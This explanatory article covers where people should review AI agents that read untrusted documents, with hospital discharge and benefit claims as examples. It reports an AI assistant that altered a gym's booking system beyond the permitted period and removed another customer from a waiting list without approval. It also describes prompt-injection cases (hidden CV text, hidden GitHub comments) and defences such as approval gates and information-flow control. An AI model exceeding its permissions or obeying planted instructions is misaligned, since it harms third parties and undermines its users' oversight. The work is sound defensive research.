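# Human review in AI workflows that act on untrusted documents, with hospital discharge and case-handling as examples

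## How document-reading agents work and where a person can step in

Human review of AI agents means stopping an automated workflow at a chosen point until a person decides whether it may continue. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps using software tools, which let it search a database, fill in a form, send a message or place an order. Hospitals, law firms, insurers and benefit offices depend on paperwork that outsiders write, so an agent working for them has to read that paperwork to be useful.

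A document is untrusted if its author has no authority over the agent, even if everything in it is true. A patient's previous clinic may report what it prescribed, and an applicant's employer may certify her wages, but neither has the authority to instruct the hospital's or the benefit office's software. Review matters because an agent that has read such a document may go on to take a consequential action, meaning a step that changes something outside its own workspace, such as sending, paying, prescribing or refusing.

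### From document to action

A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program, the application, gives it the user's request, the documents and a list of tools with a description of each. For a longer task, the model usually turns the request into a plan and works through it one tool at a time. According to Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the model selects a tool based on the request and the tool's description, and returns a structured call naming the tool and the values to use, such as a recipient and a message. The application then runs the operation and, as Anthropic describes it, sends the output back with the next request. The model reads this output along with everything before it and returns another call or a final answer. The cycle repeats until the task ends.

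A tool call changes nothing outside the workspace until something runs it. The workflow can therefore stop at a checkpoint, where the application shows the call to a person and runs it only if that person agrees. However, Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own side, so the organisation does not control when those calls run. A hospital that wants a doctor to see each prescription first therefore has to run the prescribing tool in its own application.

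Document-reading agents are vulnerable to instructions planted in a document because the user's request, the developer's instructions and the stranger's letter all reach the model in one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with attacks in which people type database commands into web forms, hoping the database will execute them. Programmers can fully prevent those attacks by sending the command and its data separately, because the database will then never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether people regard that text as instructions or data. The post gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV asking for approval,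 and the model may treat it as part of its instructions.

Prompt injection is text in a document that the model treats as an instruction when it should treat it only as data. Developers label outside text, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from its label. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", where a deputy is a component with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting for them. He doubts that anyone will ever remove the problem entirely. Current models ignore most injected text, but he still advises limiting what a confused model could do and looking for another use for the model if the remaining risk is intolerable.

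### One wrong line, three causes

Injection is only one way an untrusted document can lead to a wrong action, though it gets most of the attention in the security literature. Suppose an agent preparing a patient's discharge wrongly proposes restarting her blood thinner. A letter in the file may have contained an injected instruction to add the drug. An outside clinic's medication list may be genuine but out of date, because the family doctor stopped the drug in March. Or every record may be correct, and the model mixed up two entries. The doctor reading the draft sees the same line in all three cases.

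Detecting an injected instruction requires a different check from detecting a false statement. The check is whether the proposed step belongs to the task and whether someone with the authority to request it did so. A reviewer can often do this without medical knowledge if she can see where the proposal came from. Software can often do it too, because the check concerns the source of an action rather than the truth of a statement.

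That check misses an outdated fact, because the fact contains no instruction. The most natural form of proofreading, comparing the draft with the clinic's list, misses it too. Both contain the same error, so the doctor becomes more confident in the draft. To catch the error, she needs something from outside the document, such as the pharmacy's dispensing record, a call to the family doctor, or the patient's own account.

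When the model itself makes the mistake, comparing the draft with the source document is the right check. The work is dull, and it depends on the reviewer opening the source. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is most harmful here because the wrong lines in a fluent draft read as well as the correct ones.

So "a doctor reviews it" can mean at least three different jobs, and a workflow can do one of them well while leaving the others undone.

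### Two workflows, and what can still be undone

The discharge case runs through five steps.

| Step in hospital discharge | What can still be undone |
|---|---|
| The agent reads outside records, medication lists and patient messages | Everything, as long as no tool available at this stage can send data out |
| It reconciles the medicines, turning several conflicting lists into one that shows what to continue, change or stop | Everything, but each later step copies from this list |
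| It drafts the discharge summary and the patient's instructions | Everything, until somebody gives the instructions to the patient |
| It places prescriptions and referrals | Staff can cancel a prescription until the pharmacy dispenses it, and nobody can reverse a dose the patient has taken; staff can withdraw a referral, though not recover the waiting time |
| It sends the summary to the family doctor | A second message can correct the first, but the doctor may have acted already, and a summary sent to the wrong person stays disclosed |

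A benefit claim has a similar outline, with an exchange of letters in the middle.

| Step in a benefit claim | What can still be undone |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the applicant's letters and certificates | Everything, on the same condition as in discharge |
| It extracts facts such as income, household members and dates | Everything, while the facts stay in this one file; harder once other systems have copied them |
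| It asks the applicant for more evidence | The office can withdraw the request, but the applicant may already have paid for a certificate, missed a deadline or given up |
| It drafts a decision | Everything |
| It issues the decision | The office can revise it and pay arrears, but cannot give back the weeks without money; it may struggle to recover an overpayment that the applicant has spent |

An early step in a workflow can be harder to reverse than a later one. In the benefit claim, the request for evidence is a consequential action, though it looks like clerical routine and happens well before anyone thinks of the case as decided. In discharge, reconciliation is the most influential step, yet it is completely reversible. An error there takes a minute to fix on the day, but if it goes unnoticed it may lead to a hospital readmission a week later, because it carries over into the summary,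 the prescriptions and the patient's leaflet.

Reading a document is a reversible step only if the agent can't send information out while it reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) takes as its guiding principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The paper counts leaks among the harms to prevent, including information that escapes through a link in the agent's answer. If an agent can reach the internet while it reads a patient's file, it could leak information from the file, and that can't be undone.

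### Five places for a person

A person can review an incoming document before the agent reads it and decide to treat it as trusted for this task, which is called endorsement. This would catch a record filed under the wrong patient or a visible instruction aimed at the agent. However, the person may not see everything the agent reads. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found text on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, that is hidden from human visitors but sent in full to agents. When they tested five models on the attacks they had collected, one small model carried out 19% of them, and none of the attacks worked after software removed the hidden comments.

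*Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) examined 4,263 ordinary Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and found that 17.5% had at least one feature that can make the text a model receives differ from what a reader sees. Most of these features have innocent uses, such as hiding a sheet that holds a lookup table or attaching a description to an image. Stripping invisible text misses most of them, because the file contains both the displayed value and the extracted value. A rule that sent every such file to a person would therefore stop more than one in six files, and nearly all of these would probably be false stops, where the check delays correct work needlessly.

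Comparing the page image with the extracted text by machine is more promising. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built a detector that does this for CVs, looking for words that appear only in the extracted text. They estimate that about 93% of its alarms were genuine. Each CV took 25 seconds to check and cost just over a cent. In the same study, two general-purpose detectors designed to recognise suspicious instructions caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated CVs, and a third caught 87% by flagging almost every CV.

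A person can also approve what the agent intends to do before it opens any untrusted document. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design in which the agent fixes its list of tool calls first and cannot add to it later. In their example, a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss becomes one call to read the calendar and another to email the boss's address. Injected text in a calendar entry cannot add a third call, though it can still change what the email says. In hospital discharge, a fixed plan could ensure that the summary goes only to the registered family doctor, but it would not stop the summary from containing a wrong dose. A plan also cannot settle in advance which medicines to prescribe, because that depends on records the agent has not yet read.

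Approval, in the strict sense, is a person's permission for one specific action, given after the agent issues a call and before the call executes. The reviewer sees the recipient, the drug or the amount immediately before it takes effect, and so can stop an injected action even if nobody noticed the injection. The drawback is review load, the number of decisions people must make per task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call confirmation effective in theory but warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, also warns of rubber-stamping and recommends keeping approval for rare and irreversible actions. That advice fits software administration better than a pharmacy, where prescriptions are frequent and hard to reverse.

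A person can review the whole summary or decision once the agent has finished it. This takes one sitting per case and lets the reviewer use context, such as when a dose that looks normal by itself is wrong for a patient's kidneys. But the review may come too late to prevent some mistakes. By the time a caseworker sees a draft refusal, the agent may already have sent two unnecessary requests for evidence. Omissions are also hard to spot in a finished text. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't tell that an allergy was left out.

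An office can also audit a sample of completed cases, spending as much or as little as it chooses. The audit measures how often the workflow goes wrong, which review at the other four points where a person can step in doesn't do reliably. But it helps the people in the sample only if someone can still correct the outcome. It is also much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If the model misreads a date in 2% of cases, a random audit of 500 will find about ten examples. If an injected instruction succeeds once in 100,000 cases, the same audit has about a one in 200 chance of including an example.

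### How common injected text is outside the laboratory

That last limitation matters more if injected text is common. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for it in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's staff searched for well-known injection wordings, used the company's Gemini model to classify the hits, and checked the remaining candidates by hand. Most raw hits were false alarms, often security articles that quoted injections to explain them. The real injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to improve search rankings or keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, mostly in crude ways that suggested individuals experimenting.

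Google reported a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no overall rate, so the starting level is unknown. The archive leaves out most social media and everything people send privately.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses in the same archive's October 2025 edition, or about eight pages in a million. The true rate is presumably higher, because the search relied on known phrases and will have missed injections in unfamiliar wording. The sites' own operators had placed four fifths of the confirmed injections. In a larger collection of 15,387 injections, drawn partly from other sources, thousands tried to prevent the reuse of personal or copyrighted material and only 13 sought secrets or other protected data. The researchers also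 tested 13 models on such pages, and compliance never exceeded 8%.

Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for text that the page does not display, whatever its wording. In 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, they found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI, or 16 per million. Two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, about one in 3.3 million items. The overall rate among new items more than doubled in four months of 2026, but the hidden text that projects wrote for their own agents grew fivefold in that time, so the doubling is weak evidence of more attacks.

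Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 CVs and found hidden text meant to influence screening in about 1% of them. More than 90% of those CVs contained no instructions, only planted facts: invisible lists of skills, invented experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The researchers classify this as prompt injection. For a reviewer, it is like any other factual error, except that it is dishonest, and a check for illegitimate instructions will not catch it. The study's percentages imply that about seven CVs in ten thousand contained explicit instructions. In the longer of its two datasets, the share of manipulated CVs peaked at about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the other, the number of manipulated CVs kept rising as the total volume grew. The study did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring outcomes.

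None of these counts covers hospital records or benefit claims. The CVs are probably the best guide to benefit claims, because claimants, like job applicants, gain from a favourable reading and write to an institution that screens in bulk. If claim letters resembled CVs, an office with 100,000 claims a year would receive about 70 with hidden instructions and closer to a thousand with hidden facts. Most documents in a hospital discharge come from other clinicians, who have little to gain from steering the hospital's software. Old medication lists and the model's own errors are likely to be the everyday problems there. Injection would be rare, but it could do serious harm if the agent could prescribe or send messages.

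People who design these workflows disagree about where review should go, and their answers fall into three positions:

- A person should approve every consequential action before the agent carries it out.
- Fixed rules should block actions that depend on untrusted data, using provenance labels that follow the data and record whether it came from a trusted source, and people should decide only the exceptions.
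- Automated checks should screen single actions, and people should spend their time on plans beforehand and audits afterwards.

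## The case for human approval of every consequential action

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions without prior human approval. This advice does not cover every consequential action, since many are routine letters rather than high-impact actions.

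Amazon Web Services (AWS) comes closer. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sets a baseline in which an agent may read without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and outside messages need stricter approval.

### Why a confident model still needs a check

According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, 2026 guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, sends high-impact actions to a person however confident the model is in its answer. "The model is never the control," they write. Their guidance lets low-impact actions run unattended if the model's confidence score is high.

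A confidence score is a weak safeguard because it comes from the same model that has just read the untrusted document. Even if answers rated 99% likely are right 99 times in 100 on ordinary files, that record is poor evidence about a file written to mislead the model. Confidence also doesn't help when a medication list is genuine but outdated, because the agent may read it correctly.

The same problem arises if a model decides which actions are risky enough to need human review. AWS warns that hostile content could lead such a model to mark a request as low-risk, so the final decision should follow fixed rules. The Australian Signals Directorate also says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. In Google's office software, a central policy engine uses configuration settings to control fixed defences, including user confirmation (Gavish, 2026,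 *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

Approval matters most when nobody can undo the result, and AWS recommends it for all irreversible actions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by repeating its advice that a person should review, approve and monitor what agents do. Reports of the case mention no hostile document, but Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes confirmations in Google's browser agent as a guard against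 the model's own mistakes as well as hostile input.

Someone must also be accountable for each action. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when several agents plan, retrieve and execute parts of a task, fragmented logs can make it hard to find which component or design choice caused a wrong payment. It tells organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly. A named approver gives a patient or claimant someone to question.

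This argument is weaker than the other two, because an organisation can make someone responsible without giving them any real control. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users that they are responsible for the agent's actions, including unexpected purchases, and that the agent might buy something without their permission. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that too many approval requests shift liability to people "placed in a position to fail". It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for an error in a prescription she approved only if she had the means to spot it.

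### Sorting actions by consequence

People can't check every action, so this position needs a rule for which ones require approval. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest of these to judge when strangers write the documents, because an attacker chooses when to attack. The classification therefore depends mainly on whether staff can reverse the action, how many people or systems it reaches, and whether it affects someone's body or legal position.

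| Step | Can staff reverse it? | Reach | Bodily or legal effect | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discharge:** read records, reconcile medicines, draft the summary | Yes | The patient's file | None yet | Nobody |
| Give the patient instructions | Only until she follows them | Patient and carers | Bodily | A clinician |
| Place a prescription | Until the patient takes the drug | Patient and pharmacy | Bodily, within hours | A doctor who may prescribe |
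| Place a referral | Yes, apart from the lost time | Another clinic | Bodily, through delay | A clinician |
| Send the summary to the family doctor | Staff can correct it but not recall it | One practice | Bodily if wrong; privacy | A clinician |
| Send the summary to any other address | No | Unknown | Privacy | A clinician who has checked the address |
| **Benefit claim:** read letters, extract facts, draft the decision | Yes | The claim file | None yet | Nobody |
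| Copy facts into other systems | With difficulty | Other offices | Legal, if they act on the facts | A caseworker |
| Ask for more evidence | Partly | The applicant | Legal, if she misses the deadline | A caseworker |
| Issue an award | Partly | Applicant and public funds | Legal | A caseworker |
| Refuse, cut or reclaim a benefit | Partly | The whole household | Legal, and bodily if money for food runs out | A caseworker with power to decide |

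The tool's name alone isn't enough to classify an action. The agent uses the same tool to send a summary to the family doctor and to an unknown address, so the rule must also depend on the recipient.

Medicine reconciliation is the weak point in this scheme. It stays inside the workspace, so nobody approves it, and an error there reaches a reviewer only when the agent proposes a prescription. Omissions are worse because they produce no action to approve. If the agent leaves out a necessary referral, nobody receives a request.

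The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out using agents for prescribing or refusing benefits, even with human approval. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard for Australian government bodies is more permissive. It calls for human review at key stages and a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

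### What a valid approval needs

The reviewer has to see the exact action, including values such as the drug, dose and patient. AWS offers this in Bedrock Agents, its product for building agents. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a user telling Gemini, Google's assistant, to delete all of Saturday's events. Gemini lists the three events it found before asking for confirmation. If Gemini had included an event from the wrong day, the user could spot it in the list but not in a bare "Delete Saturday's events?"

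Attackers can manipulate approval requests. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP, a software-security foundation, lists the exploitation of people's trust in agents as a risk. The reviewer should therefore see the application's own record of the action, not the agent's paraphrase.

The action that runs must also be the one the reviewer approved. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) treats a model's output as a proposal and requires a fixed mapping from the approved action to the executed one. The application can do this simply by storing the proposed call, showing the reviewer the stored copy, and then executing that copy without passing it back through the model.

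Reviewers can rarely judge a proposed action without context. AWS recommends also showing them the agent's reasoning, the data sources and the possible consequences, with the key factors highlighted. For the outdated blood thinner in the discharge example, the useful facts are that it comes from an outside clinic's list and that the pharmacy has not dispensed it since March. The agent's reasoning deserves less weight than these sources because the model that proposed the action also wrote the reasoning, after reading the same documents.

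The reviewer needs the authority to approve the action and time to examine it. In a shopping app the user can approve her own purchase, but a ward clerk who starts a discharge task can't authorise a prescription. If nobody responds in time, AWS recommends passing the request to someone else or using a safe default, usually blocking the action. Blocking works well for a suspicious payment, but it could send a patient home on a Friday evening without her insulin, so a hospital should send unanswered requests to the doctor on call.

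An approval should also expire. The Australian Signals Directorate describes software that checks permissions once, at start-up, and then relies on a stale "allow" decision. In its example, an agent that handles customer-support requests keeps using stored permissions after an attacker takes over a connected scheduling tool. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check for each request.

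During discharge, a doctor might approve a dose at ten o'clock, and a new kidney result might arrive at eleven. Her approval should then lapse, as it should if the agent changes the dose, the patient or the recipient. Immediately before executing the call, the application can compare the call and the relevant records with what the doctor saw, and send her a new approval request if anything differs.

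AWS does allow standing permissions for routine operations. A reviewer approves a pattern once, and later actions that match it go ahead without another review. Each permission should cover a specific command, range of values or resource, and staff should be able to revoke it. A benefit office might let its agent send one fixed acknowledgement letter to each applicant's registered address. Permission to "send letters" would be too broad, because it would remove human oversight from every letter, including refusals.

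Finally, the system should record who reviewed what, what they decided, and when the request and the answer arrived. The two times are especially useful to a manager, because a doctor who regularly approves ten-line medication lists in two seconds probably isn't reading them.

### Why approval at the end can come too late

The gym customer lost their place on the waiting list before the user could have checked the finished booking. A final review would have shown the class the user wanted, but it might not have shown what happened to the other customer. Unnecessary requests for evidence in a benefit claim raise the same problem. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends control points throughout the workflow, with people able to monitor and interrupt the agent while it works, mandatory approval at decision steps, and an audit afterwards.

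Parker explains that Google's browser agent needs confirmation before it opens certain banking or medical sites, signs in with a stored password, makes a purchase or payment, or sends a message. The confirmations for opening sites and signing in guard against leaks while the agent reads, which confirmation only at the payment page would not prevent.

Google says that, by default, the agent may hand control back to the user to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before sending a message, changing the user's data, submitting a form or scheduling an event. A fixed list triggers the stop for sensitive sites, but Parker says that some of the other checks rely on models and that the agent "will try to pause" before consequential actions. This safeguard is weaker than the fixed rules that AWS recommends, and Google tells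 users to keep monitoring important tasks.

People can also turn off the approval steps. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that many developers run coding agents with automatic acceptance enabled, which gives the agent their full permissions with minimal oversight. OWASP gives no figure, but the practice suggests that a hospital shouldn't leave this setting to individual staff.

### The objection about attention

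Critics doubt that people can keep up with AI agents. *The Authority Gap*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, calls it a "dangerous fallacy" to treat a human in the loop as the ultimate safeguard for fast-moving agents. Speed is the easier part of this objection to answer, because an agent that must wait for approval can't act before its reviewer decides. The position also doesn't require a person to halt an agent. In AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse recommends containing some behaviour automatically and leaving other cases to human judgement.

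Keeping reviewers attentive is harder, and even supporters of human approval accept that too many requests lead to rubber-stamping. To address this, AWS proposes fewer and better requests. The agent would read freely and have narrow standing permissions for routine work, and people would review only decisions where their judgement can change the outcome.

This reply works well where serious actions are rare, but in a hospital they are part of every discharge. Suppose a hospital sends home 50 patients a day, each with eight prescriptions, one referral, one set of instructions and one summary. Approving each item separately would take 550 decisions. If the doctor sees all eight of a patient's prescriptions on one screen, as Gemini shows the three calendar events, the total falls to 200. But she still has to read 400 prescriptions, and fewer clicks don't guarantee that she'll catch more errors.

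AWS also suggests reducing human review over time. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the agent's recommendations and the person's decisions consistently agree, that type of operation can move to review after the fact and eventually to full autonomy. The organisation can increase human oversight again if problems appear.

However, a tired reviewer who accepts everything also produces perfect agreement. Recording outcomes helps with that, provided the harm shows up in the record. Neither outcome records nor confidence scores help with hostile documents, because a good record on ordinary files is weak evidence about the first file written to mislead the agent. AWS accepts that some limits will probably be permanent, however well the agent has performed, because the consequences are unacceptable. Prescriptions and benefit refusals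 are strong candidates for such a limit, but they are also among the decisions staff make most often.

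## The case for fixed rules on untrusted data, with people deciding the exceptions

A doctor who approves every prescription reads many that no outsider's document has influenced. Supporters of fixed rules would let software clear those and send her only the rest. Under such rules, an action needs a person's decision if it is consequential and untrusted data has influenced it, or if it would send information to someone who isn't permitted to read it. The software checks these conditions using provenance labels, which record where data came from, so whether a case reaches a person doesn't depend on the model's confidence or the reviewer's alertness.

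The method is called information-flow control, and computer scientists have used it in ordinary programs since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI agents in a system called FIDES.

### How labels spread

Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether it comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. For example, a doctor's request to the agent is trusted, but a letter from an outside clinic is not.

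When the agent combines several pieces of data, the result inherits the lowest trust level among them. A summary of nine trusted hospital records and one untrusted outside letter is therefore untrusted. The result also inherits every source's confidentiality restrictions, so only people who may read all the sources may read it. A family doctor who may read the hospital's notes but not a psychiatric clinic's letter may not read a summary of both.

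An untrusted text keeps its label when it is rewritten. *SPA* (2026) describes a system for agents that keep data from one request to the next, and gives the example of an untrusted email whose summary stays untrusted. Otherwise an attacker could get an instruction treated as trusted by having a model paraphrase it. SPA also applies the label to decisions based on untrusted data. If the agent orders a blood test only because an outside letter mentions a drug, the order inherits the letter's label even though it contains none of the letter's words.

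Software can't determine which parts of a model's input shaped its answer, so FIDES treats all of them as if they did. This is safe but crude, because once the conversation includes one outside letter, FIDES treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted.

### Two rules for tool calls

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules, which ordinary code checks before each tool call.

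- **Trusted action:** the call may run if the agent decided on it while everything in its context was trusted. Designers can also require particular values, such as the recipient, to be trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data out may run if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

Consequential tools must satisfy the trusted-action rule. Tools that send data out can satisfy either that rule or the rule that recipients must be entitled to the data. The reasoning is that a decision to send made in a trusted context reflects what the user wanted, while one that an outsider may have influenced can do little damage if the recipients were entitled to the data anyway. A hospital that also worries about the agent's own mistakes could require both rules, which Costa and colleagues say gives a stronger guarantee. When a call fails the check, the application can ask a person to approve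 it.

Suppose an outside letter contains an instruction for the discharge agent to send the patient's file to an unknown address. The agent has read the letter, so its context is untrusted and its call to send the file fails the trusted-action rule. The call also fails the permitted-flow rule, because the address doesn't belong to an authorised reader. The application blocks the call even if nobody has noticed the instruction.

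Some organisations may prefer a simpler test that needs no labels. Under Meta's 2025 Rule of Two, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or some other reliable check. A discharge agent needs all three for every patient, so under this rule every discharge goes to a person, whereas labels can distinguish between actions within the same discharge.

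### Keeping untrusted text out of the planner's sight

The two rules block much legitimate work when applied to an ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o and no attack, enforcing the rules cut completed tasks from 75% to 37% in the office environment and from 93% to 20% in Slack. The rules blocked actions the user had asked for because the agent had already read something untrusted.

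The remedy is to stop the planning model from reading untrusted text. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it, a privileged model plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the text in a variable and passes only the variable's name to the privileged model.

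Costa and colleagues work through a request to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

1. The planning model calls the email tool. The application stores the three emails in a variable.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The application stores the summary in another variable.
3. The planning model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the name of the summary variable. The application inserts the text only as it sends the message.

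The planning model has never seen an email, so its decision to send a message and its choice of recipient are still trusted. The message is untrusted, but the rules allow the agent to send it because its content did not determine what the agent did.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, extends this pattern. The planning model writes the whole task as a short program before anyone opens the untrusted data, and an interpreter runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, separating the two models protects the choice of actions, but an attacker can still alter the values those actions use, such as an address that the quarantined model extracts. CaMeL therefore records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and its policies use these records to allow or deny each call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as much more secure on AgentDojo than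 several defences that filter tools or mark outside text, with a modest drop in completed tasks.

A CaMeL plan is fixed in advance, so it can't cover a task such as booking a meeting only if an email requests one. FIDES handles this by letting the planning model query the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. An attacker can still cause a wrong "yes", but a one-bit answer can't carry an instruction to the planning model. A designer can write a policy that accepts yes-or-no answers but not free text from an untrusted source. If the planning model needs the full text, FIDES lets it read the variable that holds the text, but the planning model's context then becomes untrusted.

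Hiding untrusted text from the planning model isn't enough without the rules. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with the rules switched off, and none with the rules on. The 21 succeeded because the planning model sometimes opened a variable holding the hidden text and followed the instructions in it.

### Counting the decisions left for people

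Earlier studies compared the share of tasks completed by agents under fixed rules and by unprotected agents, and the rules appeared to lower it considerably. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because a company would rarely let an unprotected agent take consequential actions alone. The studies therefore implicitly assumed unlimited human help for the unprotected agent, while the agent under fixed rules received none.

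They propose two measures instead. The number of human interventions is how many times, across all the tasks an agent completes, a person has to step in because an action fails the rules. Task completion with at most *k* interventions is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than *k* interventions. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes one without help, one with a single approval and one with three approvals, and it fails the last. The number of interventions is four. Task completion is 25% with no interventions, 50% with at most one, and 75% with at most three.

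Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the rules and labels. Before opening a variable, Prudentia has to state why it needs the text and which actions it expects to take next. The comparison on AgentDojo includes an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action, which is close to the position in the previous section. "Labels only" is the same agent with labels and rules but no hidden variables.

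| Agent | Model | Human interventions | Tasks completed with none | Tasks completed with any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | GPT-5 | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Labels only | GPT-5 | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | GPT-5 | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | GPT-5 | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |
| Approval for every consequential action | GPT-4o | 59.4 | 28.0% | 72.2% |
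| Labels only | GPT-4o | 39.4 | 38.4% | 72.2% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 7.8 | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| Prudentia | GPT-4o | 23.8 | 42.5% | 61.4% |

With GPT-5, approving everything took about three human decisions for every four completed tasks. Prudentia needed about one for every eleven and completed more tasks. It also beat FIDES on both measures with two other reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, but by smaller margins.

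With GPT-4o, the result reversed, and Prudentia needed three times as many interventions as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help. Part of FIDES's advantage comes from the measure, which ignores failed tasks, and FIDES failed more of them. But Prudentia's saving in human time also depends on a model that can plan with the rules in mind, and GPT-4o, the only one of the four that isn't a reasoning model, seems to have done this badly. The rules themselves hold however weak the model is.

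The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use a web browser on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. The user asks the agent to comment on or upvote a post on a page where an attacker has planted instructions. Across four models, the attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 29% of GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of Reddit cases. Prudentia blocked every attack without human intervention, whereas having a person approve every consequential action would have required an average of one to four decisions per task. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, apparently because injected text no longer interfered with its work.

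The WASP result is less impressive than it looks, because the planning model didn't need to open the hidden text to upvote a post. Few steps in hospital discharge or a benefit claim can be completed without reading the text.

Both measures also rest on a generous assumption about people. Kolluri and colleagues counted interventions in runs without attacks and assumed that the person would approve each one. For attacks, they assumed that the reviewer would stop every bad action sent for review. The experiments therefore show how often an agent would have to ask, but they don't measure how good the answers would be or how long each would take.

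Because of its extra planning, Prudentia with GPT-4o cost four to ten times as much per task as the agent with labels only. The average still never exceeded seven US cents per task, much less than the cost of a minute of a doctor's time.

### One endorsement instead of ten approvals

Much of Prudentia's reduction in approval requests on tasks that depend on untrusted text comes from asking people to endorse the text instead of approving each action. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to work through an emailed to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. If the agent simply opens the email, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the agent first asks the user to endorse the email, and she does, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent carries out all ten items without asking again.

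Requesting endorsement wastes the user's time when the agent only needs to read something and report back, because no consequential action will follow. Prudentia therefore chooses whether to request it. In one recorded run, a user wanted a summary of her appointments and a password-reset link from an email. The agent reasoned that it would take no consequential action after reading the text, so it opened the text without endorsement and finished without any human decision.

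In practice, the agent should ask for the endorsement before it opens any outside document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for describing agents and their labels, in which an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data led the program to ask for it. The software still runs the step, but the result stays untrusted. Without this condition, a hostile letter could prompt the agent to seek endorsement of a second hostile letter.

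In the same language, endorsing a secret value leaves it secret. Kolluri and colleagues likewise rejected a single permission that would release private data for the rest of a task. They leave disclosures to approval of each action, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives the data.

### An outside medication list at discharge

None of these systems has a published test on real medication lists, but the to-do list example is a close parallel. The patient from the previous section has eight prescriptions, a referral, instructions and a summary for the family doctor, and the outside clinic's list still includes the discontinued blood thinner.

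| How the agent handles the list | Decisions for the doctor | What happens to the blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
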